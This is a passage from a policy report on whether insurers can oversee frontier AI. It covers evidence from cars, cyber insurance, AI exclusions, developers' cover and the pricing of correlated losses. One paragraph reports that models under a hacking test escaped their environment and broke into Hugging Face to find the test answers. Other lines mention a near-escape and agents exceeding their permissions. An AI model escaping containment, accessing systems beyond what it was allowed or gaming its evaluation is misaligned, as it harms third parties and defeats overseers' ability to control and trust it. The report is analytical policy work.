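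Deaths from anaesthesia fell, but drugs and training were also improving, so it is uncertain how much the claims research contributed. Danish researchers later randomly assigned about 20,000 surgical patients to have their blood oxygen monitored or not. The monitors detected many more episodes of low oxygen, but the trial found no clear reduction in deaths. Claims files also include only patients who sought compensation, so they can suggest what goes wrong but not how often.

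The link between insurance and safety is clearer in workers' compensation. From the 1910s, American states made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, according to Trout. Ben-Shahar and Logue add that safety improved where insurers based an employer's premium on its own past claims, especially at larger firms. Insurers weren't responsible for the whole fall, since machines changed too. They had plenty of data to learn from, because injuries were frequent and each one produced a claim.

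### Compulsory car insurance and traffic deaths

The best measurements come from car insurance, and they mostly support the sceptics. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 American states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Most states began to require drivers to carry insurance in that period, with 22 doing so by 1975 and 45 by 1997.

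Cohen and Dehejia used the new laws, which pushed some drivers into buying cover they would otherwise have gone without. Simply comparing insured and uninsured drivers would have been misleading, because cautious people may be more likely to buy insurance. To isolate the effect of the extra cover, Cohen and Dehejia left out states and years with "no-fault" rules, under which drivers claim mainly from their own insurers and have less liability to others. They found that traffic deaths rose as the share of uninsured drivers fell. Drivers who stayed uninsured may have driven more carefully to avoid getting caught, which would hide part of the effect.

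They also estimated that limits on liability under no-fault laws raised deaths by about 6 percent. Earlier studies of no-fault had found more deaths, fewer deaths or no significant change, and Trout, citing a 2010 RAND review, argues that there is no conclusive evidence of more accidents. An earlier study by Derrig and colleagues had found no significant effect of compulsory insurance on deaths.

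*On the Road Again* compares road deaths in 48 US states from 1982 to 2006, when ten of them raised the minimum car insurance that drivers must carry. After adjustment for income, weather, alcohol consumption, speed limits and other differences, a 1 percent higher minimum was associated with about 0.1 percent more deaths. If that held nationally, raising every minimum by 10 percent would add roughly 400 deaths to a yearly toll of 40,000. The estimate depends heavily on the ten states that raised their minimums, where deaths fell, but more slowly than elsewhere.

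The same paper reviews research from other countries:

- In Israel, cutting the cost of an accident to the driver by $100 led to about 10 percent more accidents.
- In Portugal, data from one large insurer implied that a 20 percent deductible could prevent about 1,500 accidents a year.
- In France, one study found no significant moral hazard. A later one found it among drivers with less than 15 years' experience.
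- In Quebec, collisions and traffic violations fell after insurers began to base premiums on drivers' records.

The Quebec result suggests that insurers can undo some of the carelessness they cause. An American study cited by Trout suggests the same. Drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount were safer than average to begin with, and became 30 percent safer under monitoring.

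Comparisons between states also miss the ways insurers helped drivers nationwide. Insurers funded research on safer cars and lobbied for airbags, and American traffic deaths per mile driven fell by 90 percent over the 20th century. Safer cars go on sale in every state at once, so their benefit doesn't appear as a difference between states.

A motorist's policy is too small to justify close monitoring by the insurer, but a developer with a $2 billion policy could expect its insurer to send engineers. The car studies are therefore strongest as evidence against a broad insurance mandate with low coverage limits, which Trout also opposes. But they do show that moral hazard can cause deaths even when careless people risk their own lives, and most accidents would not put a developer's managers in such danger.

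### What happened in cyber insurance

Both sides of the AI debate cite cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and other computer failures. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, trace it to a 2002 California law that made companies tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Lawsuits followed, and insurers began to cover the cost.

In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the market. Officials hoped insurers would use claims to learn which defences worked and give discounts to companies that used them. Insurers could also update their requirements every year, much faster than a government could change its rules. Supporters of AI insurance now make almost the same argument.

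Sharkey and Abraham report in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that the American cyber insurance market has grown to $16.5 billion. Despite his doubts about insurers as regulators, Abraham expects AI insurance to grow similarly. But Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers mainly helped customers pay for attacks and avoid liability, and did little to make customers' systems more secure.

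Insurers' first difficulty was assessing their customers' security. They usually sent customers a long questionnaire, and a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) even if some of its old accounts lacked it. Proper checks required engineers and access to the customer's systems. Schwarcz and Wolff say in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that brokers and clients pressed insurers to keep assessments light, and that many insurers kept using questionnaires to avoid upsetting customers. Insurers mostly based premiums on revenue and industry, so a hospital that spent an extra $2 million on security could pay about as much as a similar hospital that didn't.

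Insurers also lacked data. Companies had to report stolen personal information but not most other attacks, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations. Even insurers' own claims files were incomplete. The lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes didn't want investigators to record which safeguards the company had, because people suing it might obtain the report. Trout accepts this criticism and adds that lawyers sometimes kept the findings from the company itself, so it couldn't learn from the attack.

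A wave of ransomware attacks followed, in which criminals locked companies' files and demanded payment to unlock them. Claims jumped unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurance may have made the attacks worse. Suppose criminals demand $1 million from a company that would lose $5 million from a long shutdown. An insurer that covers both saves $4 million by paying the ransom. The criminals can then use the $1 million to attack other companies, most of them insured elsewhere.

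Avraham and Porat argue that ransom payments finance more frequent and more sophisticated attacks, which in turn increase demand for insurance. Their reasoning about incentives is sound, but the size of the effect is hard to establish because many attacks go unreported. Kidnap insurers also risk encouraging more crime when they cover ransoms, but Trout thinks they have handled this problem better because a few firms dominate the market and can coordinate.

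Many cyber insurers protected themselves against the worst events by excluding attacks by foreign states or on critical infrastructure. They also strictly limited how much cover they sold, because a flaw in Windows or Amazon's cloud could hit customers in every country and industry at once.

The optimists' best evidence is more recent. Some insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, often with help from cloud companies, and have come to agree on requiring defences such as multi-factor authentication and software that monitors individual computers for intruders. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness with making such measures standard.

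Trout adds that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, when the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion in insured losses, American insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of their cyber premiums in claims. The share rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he blames on the pandemic and the sudden move to remote work, but it has since returned to its earlier level. Insurers evidently charge enough overall to cover their claims. But exclusions and low limits help keep claims payments down, and an insurer can make a good profit from customers with poor security.

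Wolff now sounds slightly more positive about the cyber record. In Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), she writes that insurers gave better advice once they had more incidents to study, and that regulation became more active after an attack on a major American oil pipeline. The debate still lacks a measurement, like those for cars, of whether insurance reduces attacks on the companies that buy it. The recent practices are promising but took about 20 years to develop.

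### Does frontier AI meet the conditions for success?

Insurers seem to have prevented losses most often when they specialised in an industry and could see what caused its accidents. Trout writes that even the sceptics accept that specialist insurers can do this well. Frontier AI has some of the conditions that help insurers prevent losses, but lacks others.

| Helpful condition | Record elsewhere | Frontier AI |
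|---|---|---|
| A few customers with large policies | Present for reactors, absent for cars | Present |
| A specialised insurer that doesn't fear losing customers to laxer rivals | Present for reactors, absent for most cyber cover | Absent unless developers or government create one |
| Dangers that an inspector can find | Present for boilers, weak for cyber | Partly present |
| Frequent claims to learn from | Present for workplace injuries and medicine | Absent for catastrophes |
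| Slowly changing technology | Present for boilers and reactors | Absent |
| Clear rules on who must pay | Present for workplace injuries and reactors | Mostly absent |

Inspection is the most disputed of these. Trout says insurers can learn about AI more easily than they once could about reactors, because testers can cheaply attack a live model, which nobody can do to a power plant. Such a test can show that a model helps with a cyberattack, but not how often criminals will try one or whether a better tester would have found something worse.

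Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to find AI harder to oversee than cybersecurity. If a criminal writes malware with a model, the victim and its insurer may never find out that AI was involved. There is also little agreement on which safeguards work. And because AI losses fall under general liability, cyber and professional policies, insurers may not build expertise in any one department.

Trout replies that AI involves fewer intelligent opponents than cybersecurity, because many AI failures are accidents. That is true of AI failures in general, but large cyberattacks and biological attacks are deliberate.

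An insurer might still do some good by requiring basic precautions, which it could do without a sophisticated model of the risk. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13 percent of the companies surveyed had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97 percent of those lacked proper controls on who could use their AI systems. They take this as a sign of how hard AI is to secure, but it also suggests that some companies neglect basic precautions. Frontier developers presumably have such controls already, so requiring them would improve security less there.

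Research on pollution gives some support to Trout's argument about catastrophes. In the studies Trout cites, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against disasters such as leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced them. These findings may not carry over to frontier AI, because inspectors can test tanks for leaks and there have been enough leaks for researchers to count.

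Long delays before claims would further weaken an AI insurer's influence over developers. Workers breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s and sued decades later, when higher premiums could no longer change how employers had behaved. A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them, so it could face a similar gap between a bad decision and the resulting claim.

The Institute for Law & AI's commentary on California's AI policy, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), warns that insurance probably won't work without liability. Developers' liability for catastrophes is still unsettled, and an insurer that doubts a court would hold its customer liable has more reason to prepare a legal defence than to pay for safety research.

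Judging by this record, leaving AI insurance to ordinary competition would probably repeat the early years of cyber insurance. A single specialised insurer or mutual would have better prospects. It would still be attempting something unusual, because the nuclear operators formed their mutual after a disaster frightened them into cooperating, and the machines their mutual insured changed slowly.

### Accountability and crowding out

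Some objections would apply even to an insurer that was good at preventing losses. Voters can't remove an underwriter who accepts too much risk, as they could a legislator. CSIS argues that for many American businesses, losing insurance for an activity amounts to a ban. An insurance mandate would make it an actual ban for frontier developers, because one private insurer could stop a company from operating.

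An insurer also sets its priorities according to the compensation it might have to pay, and these priorities can differ from the public's. American courts base part of the damages for a death on the victim's lost earnings, so if two precautions each saved ten lives, an insurer would gain more from the one that protected high earners.

Supporters can answer that legislators would still make the main decisions. They would choose who must buy insurance, for which harms and up to what limit, and they could change the rules on damages if they disliked the results. They could give developers a right to appeal when an insurer refuses cover. This answers the objection reasonably well for harms that everyone wants to prevent, but less well for the questions Hadfield and Clark want to keep under democratic control. People disagree about the goal in those cases, and insurers would settle the matter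 by setting premiums, without any public debate.

A related worry is that insurers would lobby to limit their customers' liability. Trout notes that lawyers for injured people lobby in the other direction, and cites a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little sign of the insurance lobby's influence. This is some reassurance about ordinary insurers, but a mutual owned by the frontier developers would have its owners' interests to serve as well as its own interests as an insurer.

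The other objection is that private oversight may crowd out public regulation. Governments may not hire experts or write rules if they believe insurers are handling the problem. This seems to have happened in cybersecurity. In 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, the United States enacted a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, but the requirement had still not taken effect in October 2025. Schwarcz and Wolff think the government could have started collecting this information 20 years earlier if officials hadn't left it to the private sector. They may be too confident, since businesses might have resisted a reporting law anyway.

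Trout considers the concern well founded but says private and public regulation can strengthen each other. Insurers supported airbags before government required them, and INPO could threaten to report a badly run plant to the federal regulator. The nuclear example depended on a regulator that already had inspectors and the power to close plants. Most governments have nothing comparable for frontier AI, so handing oversight to insurers first would be riskier than it was for reactors.

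Schwarcz and Wolff would therefore start with public rules on reporting, testing and audits. They admit that officials will find it as hard as insurers do to decide which safeguards to require. Trout also wants disclosure rules, because they make it harder for insurers and developers to hide damaging evidence. Wolff, writing in Tufts Now, says that better disclosure could help insurers price and manage a wider range of AI risks. The two sides disagree about compulsory insurance, but both want developers to reveal more about their safeguards and accidents. A government could require that without waiting for an insurance market to form.

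## What insurers now cover and refuse to cover

Insurers already have to decide how to handle AI losses, though they know little about their customers' safeguards or accidents. Most businesses that use AI have some cover for these losses under their existing policies, which insurers may withdraw. The frontier developers that build the models have never had enough cover.

### Silent cover

Many business policies do not mention AI. If a chatbot causes a loss that the policy would cover from an employee, the insurer will probably have to pay, even though it did not consider AI when it set the premium. Insurers call this silent cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. A legal citation that a model made up may count as professional negligence, and a fake video of a chief executive that tricks staff into sending money may fall under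 a crime policy.

The customer pays nothing extra for silent cover but can't be sure of having it until a claim arises. The insurer and customer may then disagree over whether AI caused the loss, was the product that failed, or was only incidental. Customers can lose such coverage disputes. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction, and CSIS treats the case as a warning about AI.

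Insurers often don't know that they have taken on AI risk. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at the London insurance market Lloyd's, surveyed 144 people in the market. It found that insurers collected little information about customers' use of AI before setting a price.

GovAI's July 2026 report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent, according to CSIS, so insurers have charged nothing for it. The estimate can only be rough, because insurers seldom record which customers use agents. The report's 37 authors include researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and RAND, and staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works. Several of their employers would profit from selling a replacement for silent cover.

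### The new exclusions

An insurer can end silent cover by adding an exclusion when a policy is renewed. Many American insurers take their wording from the Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 the office made three generative AI exclusions available for general liability insurance. Generative AI means systems that produce content such as text, images or code, so the exclusions do not apply to older software that only spots faults on a production line.

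Suppose a company makes pressure cookers and runs a chatbot for its customers. The chatbot gives one customer the wrong instructions for releasing steam, and she burns her hand. It also falsely tells people that a rival's cookers explode, and the rival sues. General liability insurance would ordinarily cover the burn as bodily injury and the rival's claim as "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.

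| Form | What it removes | The burned customer's claim | The rival's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Excluded | Excluded |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | Still covered | Excluded |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, where the company insures its products under a separate policy | Excluded | Outside that policy anyway |

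The insurer W.R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion, which covers any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including a product or service that incorporates the technology. Suppose the cooker had a faulty valve and the burned customer never spoke to the chatbot. If her lawyer alleged that the company had designed the valve with AI, the insurer could refuse the claim even if the allegation was false. CSIS considers this excessive. Such refusals may be less common than the wording allows, because a lawyer who wants the insurer to pay has a good reason to leave AI out of the complaint. But so much office software now includes AI that an insurer could often find a connection even if the complaint didn't mention one.

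More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, most of them using the three standard forms. In April The Information, a technology news site, reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests. These figures show how many insurers sought or received permission to exclude AI, though CSIS reads them as a retreat. An insurer with an approved form still has to decide whether to attach it, to which customers' policies and at which renewal. AIG, which filed for exclusions, told the Financial Times it had "no plans to implement them at this time", according to Futurism's *Mind Your P's and C's*.

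It is unclear how many businesses have lost cover. Each state's commissioner sees only that state's filings, and CSIS says no institution has compiled a national picture. Surplus lines insurers can also exclude AI without appearing in the filings, because they are exempt from some state rules and generally don't need approval for their wording.

CSIS also relies on a table that the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, adapted from Aon's work in October 2025. The table shows whether eight kinds of business insurance cover each of 14 AI risks. Of the 112 combinations, it marks 90 as excluded, nine as limited and 13 as available. The number of exclusions exaggerates the gap, because a business needs only one policy to cover each risk. Cyber insurance covered privacy breaches involving AI, so it mattered little if a general liability policy excluded them. Injury and property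 damage from defective AI were also still insurable, as was discrimination by AI hiring tools. Some of the other risks were not covered by any of the eight kinds of insurance.

Insurers have reason to worry. The cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to Testudo, a company that sells insurance against them. Part of that growth reflects the low starting point, since ChatGPT was only released in late 2022, but the count more than doubled in the last year of the period.

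The next exclusions will probably concern AI agents. Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that the Insurance Services Office was drafting them. Some policies may already fail to cover damage by agents, by accident. A cyber policy might cover damage by a "user" and define a user as an employee or contractor. If an agent with a valid password deleted a customer's database, the insurer could argue that no user had done it. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised companies to check how their policies define "user".

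### What the frontier developers have

OpenAI's reported insurance cover is far below what a series of multibillion-dollar lawsuits could cost. In October 2025, the Financial Times article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reported that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, with Aon as its broker. The article also cites a second person familiar with the policy, who said the true figure was much lower.

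A $300 million policy would have paid a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors to settle a copyright lawsuit. It would pay 0.06 percent of the $500 billion disaster in the earlier example. It is far below the $20 billion that Trout assumes is the most the market can supply to one company.

CSIS says Anthropic is paying its copyright settlement from its own balance sheet, which may overstate the company's share. The news site Semafor, summarising the Financial Times, wrote that some of the money would come from the company's own funds. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that insurance did not fully pay for the settlement. The case was a commercial dispute with a known number of books and authors, which made the loss much easier to insure than a catastrophe.

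Anthropic has since warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). The warning appears in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, which became public on 26 October. Anthropic also says there that insurers may lack the necessary expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

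Companies use this part of a prospectus to list almost anything that could go wrong, partly because shareholders can sue over a risk that the company hid, so the sentence isn't evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Its claim about capacity does have support from the insurance industry, though. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry didn't yet have enough capacity for companies that provide models. He was speaking of insurance for developers generally, so the shortage already affects cover for losses well short of a catastrophe.

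OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, which are insurers they would own. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not have one. A captive adds no outside money unless it buys reinsurance. Victims might still benefit, because the captive's money would remain set aside if the rest of the company collapsed.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits. By then OpenAI had raised about $60 billion and Anthropic $32 billion, according to Semafor. Investors thus bear much of the risk that an insurer would otherwise bear, and they have much more at stake than any insurer. But unlike an insurer, they gain if the developer beats its competitors.

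Developers also protect themselves through their contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and Anthropic and other developers offer similar terms. If a retailer pays $1 million a year for a model and the model's mistakes cost it $10 million, it can recover at most $1 million from the developer. The retailer's own insurer might pay the other $9 million, but if the policy excludes AI, the retailer would have to pay it. Large customers could in principle demand better terms, but only a few companies sell frontier models, and many customers accept terms they would refuse from other suppliers.

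Intellectual property is an exception to the cap. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google promise to pay if someone sues a customer for infringement over what a model produced. Sellers reports that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises of this general kind, and the rising cost of insuring its directors and officers.

A liability cap binds only customers who have agreed to it, so it doesn't protect a developer from claims by anyone else. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their safeguards switched off. The models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The two companies had no contract at the time. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full record of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published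 its report. Most victims of a catastrophe would also have no contract with the developer. They could sue for all their losses, but would first have to show that the developer was legally responsible.

### AI policies on sale

A few insurers now sell policies that explicitly cover AI losses and charge for that cover. The main policies differ in what triggers a payout. Air Canada lost about 800 Canadian dollars because its chatbot gave a passenger false information, and another airline could have the same problem on a larger scale.

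| Policy | What triggers payment | When the airline could claim | Highest limit per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | The system performs worse than a level agreed in advance | When the chatbot's measured error rate passes, for example, 3 percent | Within the market's general ceiling of $25 million to $50 million |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false statements by a model, other inaccuracies or regulatory violations | When the chatbot's false statements cause a covered loss | $25 million |
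| Testudo | Legal action over generative AI during the policy period | When passengers sue | Within the same general ceiling |
| AIUC | A covered failure of an AI agent, if the customer holds an AIUC-1 certificate | When a certified chatbot causes the loss | $50 million |

Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold aiSure since 2018. The insurance pays according to a measurement of the AI system's performance, so the customer does not have to wait for a lawsuit or prove that anyone was careless. Munich Re insured one tool for screening mortgage applications after evaluating it. The method works for systems that make thousands of similar decisions, because someone can count their errors. It would not work for the risk that a model helps start an epidemic, which nobody can measure by counting past cases.

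Armilla chooses customers and writes policies for insurers in the Lloyd's market, which provide the capital. Testudo began selling its policy in January 2026, mainly to medium-sized and large businesses that use generative AI. Its cover is claims-made, so a business that let the policy lapse would ordinarily have no cover for a later lawsuit, even over an error made while the policy was in force.

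AIUC's insurance comes closest to what supporters of oversight by insurers want. Customers must hold a certificate for AIUC-1, the company's own standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, and outside assessors test their agents every three months. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026. Quarterly testing is stricter than the yearly audit for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and AIUC has a reason to care about the results because a bad agent leads to claims. But AIUC also earns more by certifying more customers. And if a customer replaced the model behind its agent the day after a test, the new model could go untested for almost three months.

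Other insurers have added AI cover to existing products. In June 2026 CFC wrote it into seven of its product lines. AXA XL began offering an addition to its cyber policy in October 2024. The addition covers harms such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from, but only if the customer develops or runs its own generative model. A company that only subscribes to ChatGPT doesn't qualify, which excludes most small businesses.

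Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, older policies and exclusions. They found insurers were specialising. Munich Re, for example, concentrates on models whose performance declines over time, and Coalition on deepfakes and AI-enabled cyberattacks. Three people classified each combination using insurers' public descriptions, which can suggest broader cover than the contracts provide. The researchers therefore treat their count of covered threats as an upper bound.

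### Plans for a larger market

The highest of these limits is $50 million. GovAI's report argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates. It proposes eight components. Insurers would start with shared records of incidents and models of how a catastrophe could spread. Standards would describe what a careful customer does, and contracts would define which losses the insurer pays for. With these in place, an insurer could choose its customers, set prices and monitor customers during the year. The eighth component is claims handling, which would supply data for the next round of pricing.

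The report proposes that NIST run a voluntary database of AI incidents, modeled on one in aviation. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of mistakes and near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers, and it now receives tens of thousands a year. It removes names from the reports and gives people who file them some protection from punishment. Companies might well report an AI agent that approved a false invoice, but they would be less willing to report that a model had nearly escaped from a test. For severe incidents, CSIS would add a legal duty to report.

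The 2030 target is ambitious because it depends on insurers sharing information with their competitors, which cyber insurers never did systematically. The paper also acknowledges that AI agents are becoming harder to insure, because their abilities appear to be growing faster than their reliability. Since many businesses depend on a few developers' models, one fault could affect many policyholders at once.

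China's government is trying to build a market for AI insurance. On 2 March 2026, four government agencies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priorities. The agencies call for a national system of reserves to support specialised policies, and for trials in three regions, including the area around Beijing. The state-controlled People's Insurance Company of China already sells a separate policy for generative AI. It covers claims that AI-generated material infringed intellectual property, used a person's likeness or damaged a reputation.

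Premiums for technology insurance in China reportedly grew by about 44 percent in 2025, compared with about 7 percent for the whole insurance industry. That growth came before the guidelines and includes insurance for many technologies besides AI, so it isn't evidence that the guidelines work. A state-controlled insurer can accept business that a private one would refuse as unprofitable. This may help Chinese companies adopt AI, which is the purpose of the policy, but an insurer under orders to expand is less free to turn away careless customers.

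### Retreat or a slow start?

Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS report, thinks American insurers are retreating and that government should act before exclusions become normal. He fears that the next renewals will leave many businesses without cover and slow their use of AI. As an example of what losing insurance can do, he cites 2012, when the United States and its European allies cut off liability insurance for most tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so Iran's exports fell steeply. Fathom, the nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, sponsored the research, and licensing verifiers is one of Allen's recommendations.

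The measure worked because the ports turned away uninsured ships. Some businesses require insurance from their suppliers, and those suppliers could suffer as Allen expects. But OpenAI and Anthropic have kept building and selling models with far less cover than they might need for their lawsuits. Unless a law makes cover compulsory, a frontier developer can keep operating after insurers refuse to cover it.

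Sharkey and Abraham wrote in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove overblown or groundless. Insurers have already paid some AI claims under ordinary policies, and the two expect separate AI cover to develop as cyber cover did. CFC, Coalition and AIUC all began writing AI cover in 2025 and 2026 without government help, which supports their view, as does a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries. More than 90 percent saw a need for AI cover, and more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 percent extra for it. Those answers don't commit them to buying, however, and insurers may need to charge more than 10 percent extra.

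The exclusions fit either reading, because insurers also removed hacking losses from general policies before they sold separate cyber cover. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. The cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and Allen thinks businesses adopting AI can't wait that long.

Allen would speed things up with the incident database and a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI, excludes it or is silent on it. Lloyd's announced a similar rule for cyber risks in 2019 and phased it in from 2020. Allen accepts that a deadline would lead insurers to add some exclusions, but customers would at least know what cover they lacked and could look for it elsewhere.

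Sharkey and Abraham probably have the better argument about everyday business losses. The new policies are small, but insurers are competing to sell them and customers appear to want them. Allen's proposals for better information would still be worthwhile, because a market can grow without making anyone safer. Abraham himself has argued, with Schwarcz, that insurers do little to reduce risk beyond offsetting the risk that insurance itself adds.

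The outcome of this dispute matters much less for catastrophic risk. Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to shut down the computers of 500 hospitals. If the hospitals' insurers have added broad AI exclusions, the hospitals may have to bear the loss. If the policies still don't mention AI, the insurers may have to pay for a disaster they never priced, and some will contest the wording. Either way, the developer pays only if the hospitals or their insurers sue it and win.

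A thriving market for AI policies would help a little more, because incident records and regular testing could expose agents that exceed their permissions, which also matters for preventing a loss of control. But customers buy these policies for ordinary failures, and an AIUC-1 certificate for an airline's chatbot doesn't show whether the underlying model can help someone make a pathogen. GovAI's report treats catastrophes separately and predicts that they will need purpose-built arrangements, possibly including a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers. AIUC's highest coverage limit would have to grow 40-fold to reach $2 billion, the minimum Trout would require.

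## Whether catastrophic AI losses can be priced

An insurer that misprices a $50 million AI policy can absorb the loss and charge more next year, but mispricing cover for a catastrophe could bankrupt it. Before selling such cover, an insurer would want to know how often these disasters happen, how much they cost and how many customers would claim at once. Nobody has good answers for frontier AI, but some researchers think insurers could set a useful price anyway.

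### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria from Baruch Berliner's 1982 book on the limits of insurability. In October 2025 the Geneva Association applied them to generative AI.

| Criterion | What an insurer wants | The concern about generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic checks on a system's output, it is hard to tell whether failures are random |
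| Maximum possible loss | The worst case is within the insurer's means | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a huge scale |
| Average loss | A typical claim is moderate | Misinformation and regulatory fines can be very expensive |
| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate | Data is scarce, though enough losses should occur in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The customer doesn't know much more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check how customers manage their systems |
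| Adequate premium | The price covers claims and costs, and customers can afford it | Charges for uncertainty may be too high for small businesses |
| Acceptable limits | The policy pays enough to be worth buying | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover is consistent with society's values | Policymakers may object to cover for harmful or biased content |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is clear | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

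The first five criteria are actuarial, and all the most serious problems were in this group. In its summary, the Geneva Association singles out maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry. The worst grade on its scale means that a risk violates the requirements of traditional insurance. The association calls its grades subjective and thinks insurers can still cover generative AI with specialised products and better risk models. It considers older AI, built for narrow tasks such as classification, relatively insurable.

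That assessment concerned ordinary businesses. The risk of a catastrophe caused by a frontier model would do worse on several criteria. The medium-term improvement in loss data would not happen, because an insurer can't wait for a series of catastrophes to learn how often they happen. The worst case could also exceed the whole industry's capital. But information asymmetry might be easier to reduce, since an insurer with only a few frontier developers as customers could inspect each one closely.

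### One cause, many claims

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a $10 million limit. Each customer has a 1 percent chance a year of a loss that uses up the whole limit. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $100 million in total. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation of the total is about $31 million, and a year with more than $200 million in claims is very rare.

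Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same AI model, and only a fault in that model can cause the loss. The expected cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing and a 1 percent chance of owing $10 billion.

Most real portfolios fall somewhere between these extremes. If there are *n* policies, each with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two is ρ, then:

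Standard deviation of the total = σ × √(n × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

Here σ, the standard deviation of the loss on one policy, is about $1 million. A correlation of only 0.01 between policies raises the standard deviation of the total loss from $31 million to about $104 million, because 1,000 policies form almost 500,000 pairs and each pair adds to the variance.

The insurer also needs far more capital when losses share a cause. The table assumes that the insurer must hold enough capital to survive 99.5 percent of years, as European rules require, and that investors want an extra 8 percent a year for putting their money at risk. The table leaves out running costs.

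| | Independent losses | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Standard deviation | $31 million | $995 million |
| Money needed to survive 99.5 percent of years | About $190 million | $10 billion |
| Premium per policy | About $115,000 | About $900,000 |

The customers in the second column pay nearly eight times as much although their own risk is the same. Their premium is 9 percent of the limit, within the 6 to 10 percent that insurers suggested to Trout for catastrophic AI cover. The match depends on the assumed 8 percent return, but it shows how a seemingly exorbitant price could mostly reflect the cost of capital.

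Leung and colleagues consider dependence on a few frontier models the clearest new problem in insuring AI. They cite Aon's Kevin Kalinich, who said insurers might absorb a very large loss at one company but couldn't readily price an AI provider's mistake that created "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many policyholders. A developer's liability insurer would be partly protected, because all claims against the developer would fall under one policy limit. The insurers of its customers and victims would not have that protection, and many might depend on the same reinsurers.

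### Losses with a heavy tail

The most a house fire can destroy is the house and its contents. Epidemics and cyberattacks have no obvious ceiling, and a few events can cause most of the total damage. Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is $1 million, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* million dollars is:

P(loss > x) = 1 ÷ x^α

The exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. When α is 1, one loss in 50 exceeds $50 million and one in 50,000 exceeds $50 billion. The insurer's expected payout per event, in millions of dollars, is then 1 + ln(L), where L is the limit in millions. This is $4.9 million with a $50 million limit and $11.8 million with a $50 billion limit. Each tenfold increase in the limit adds $2.3 million, so without a limit the expected payout is infinite.

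The price also depends heavily on the exponent once the limit is high:

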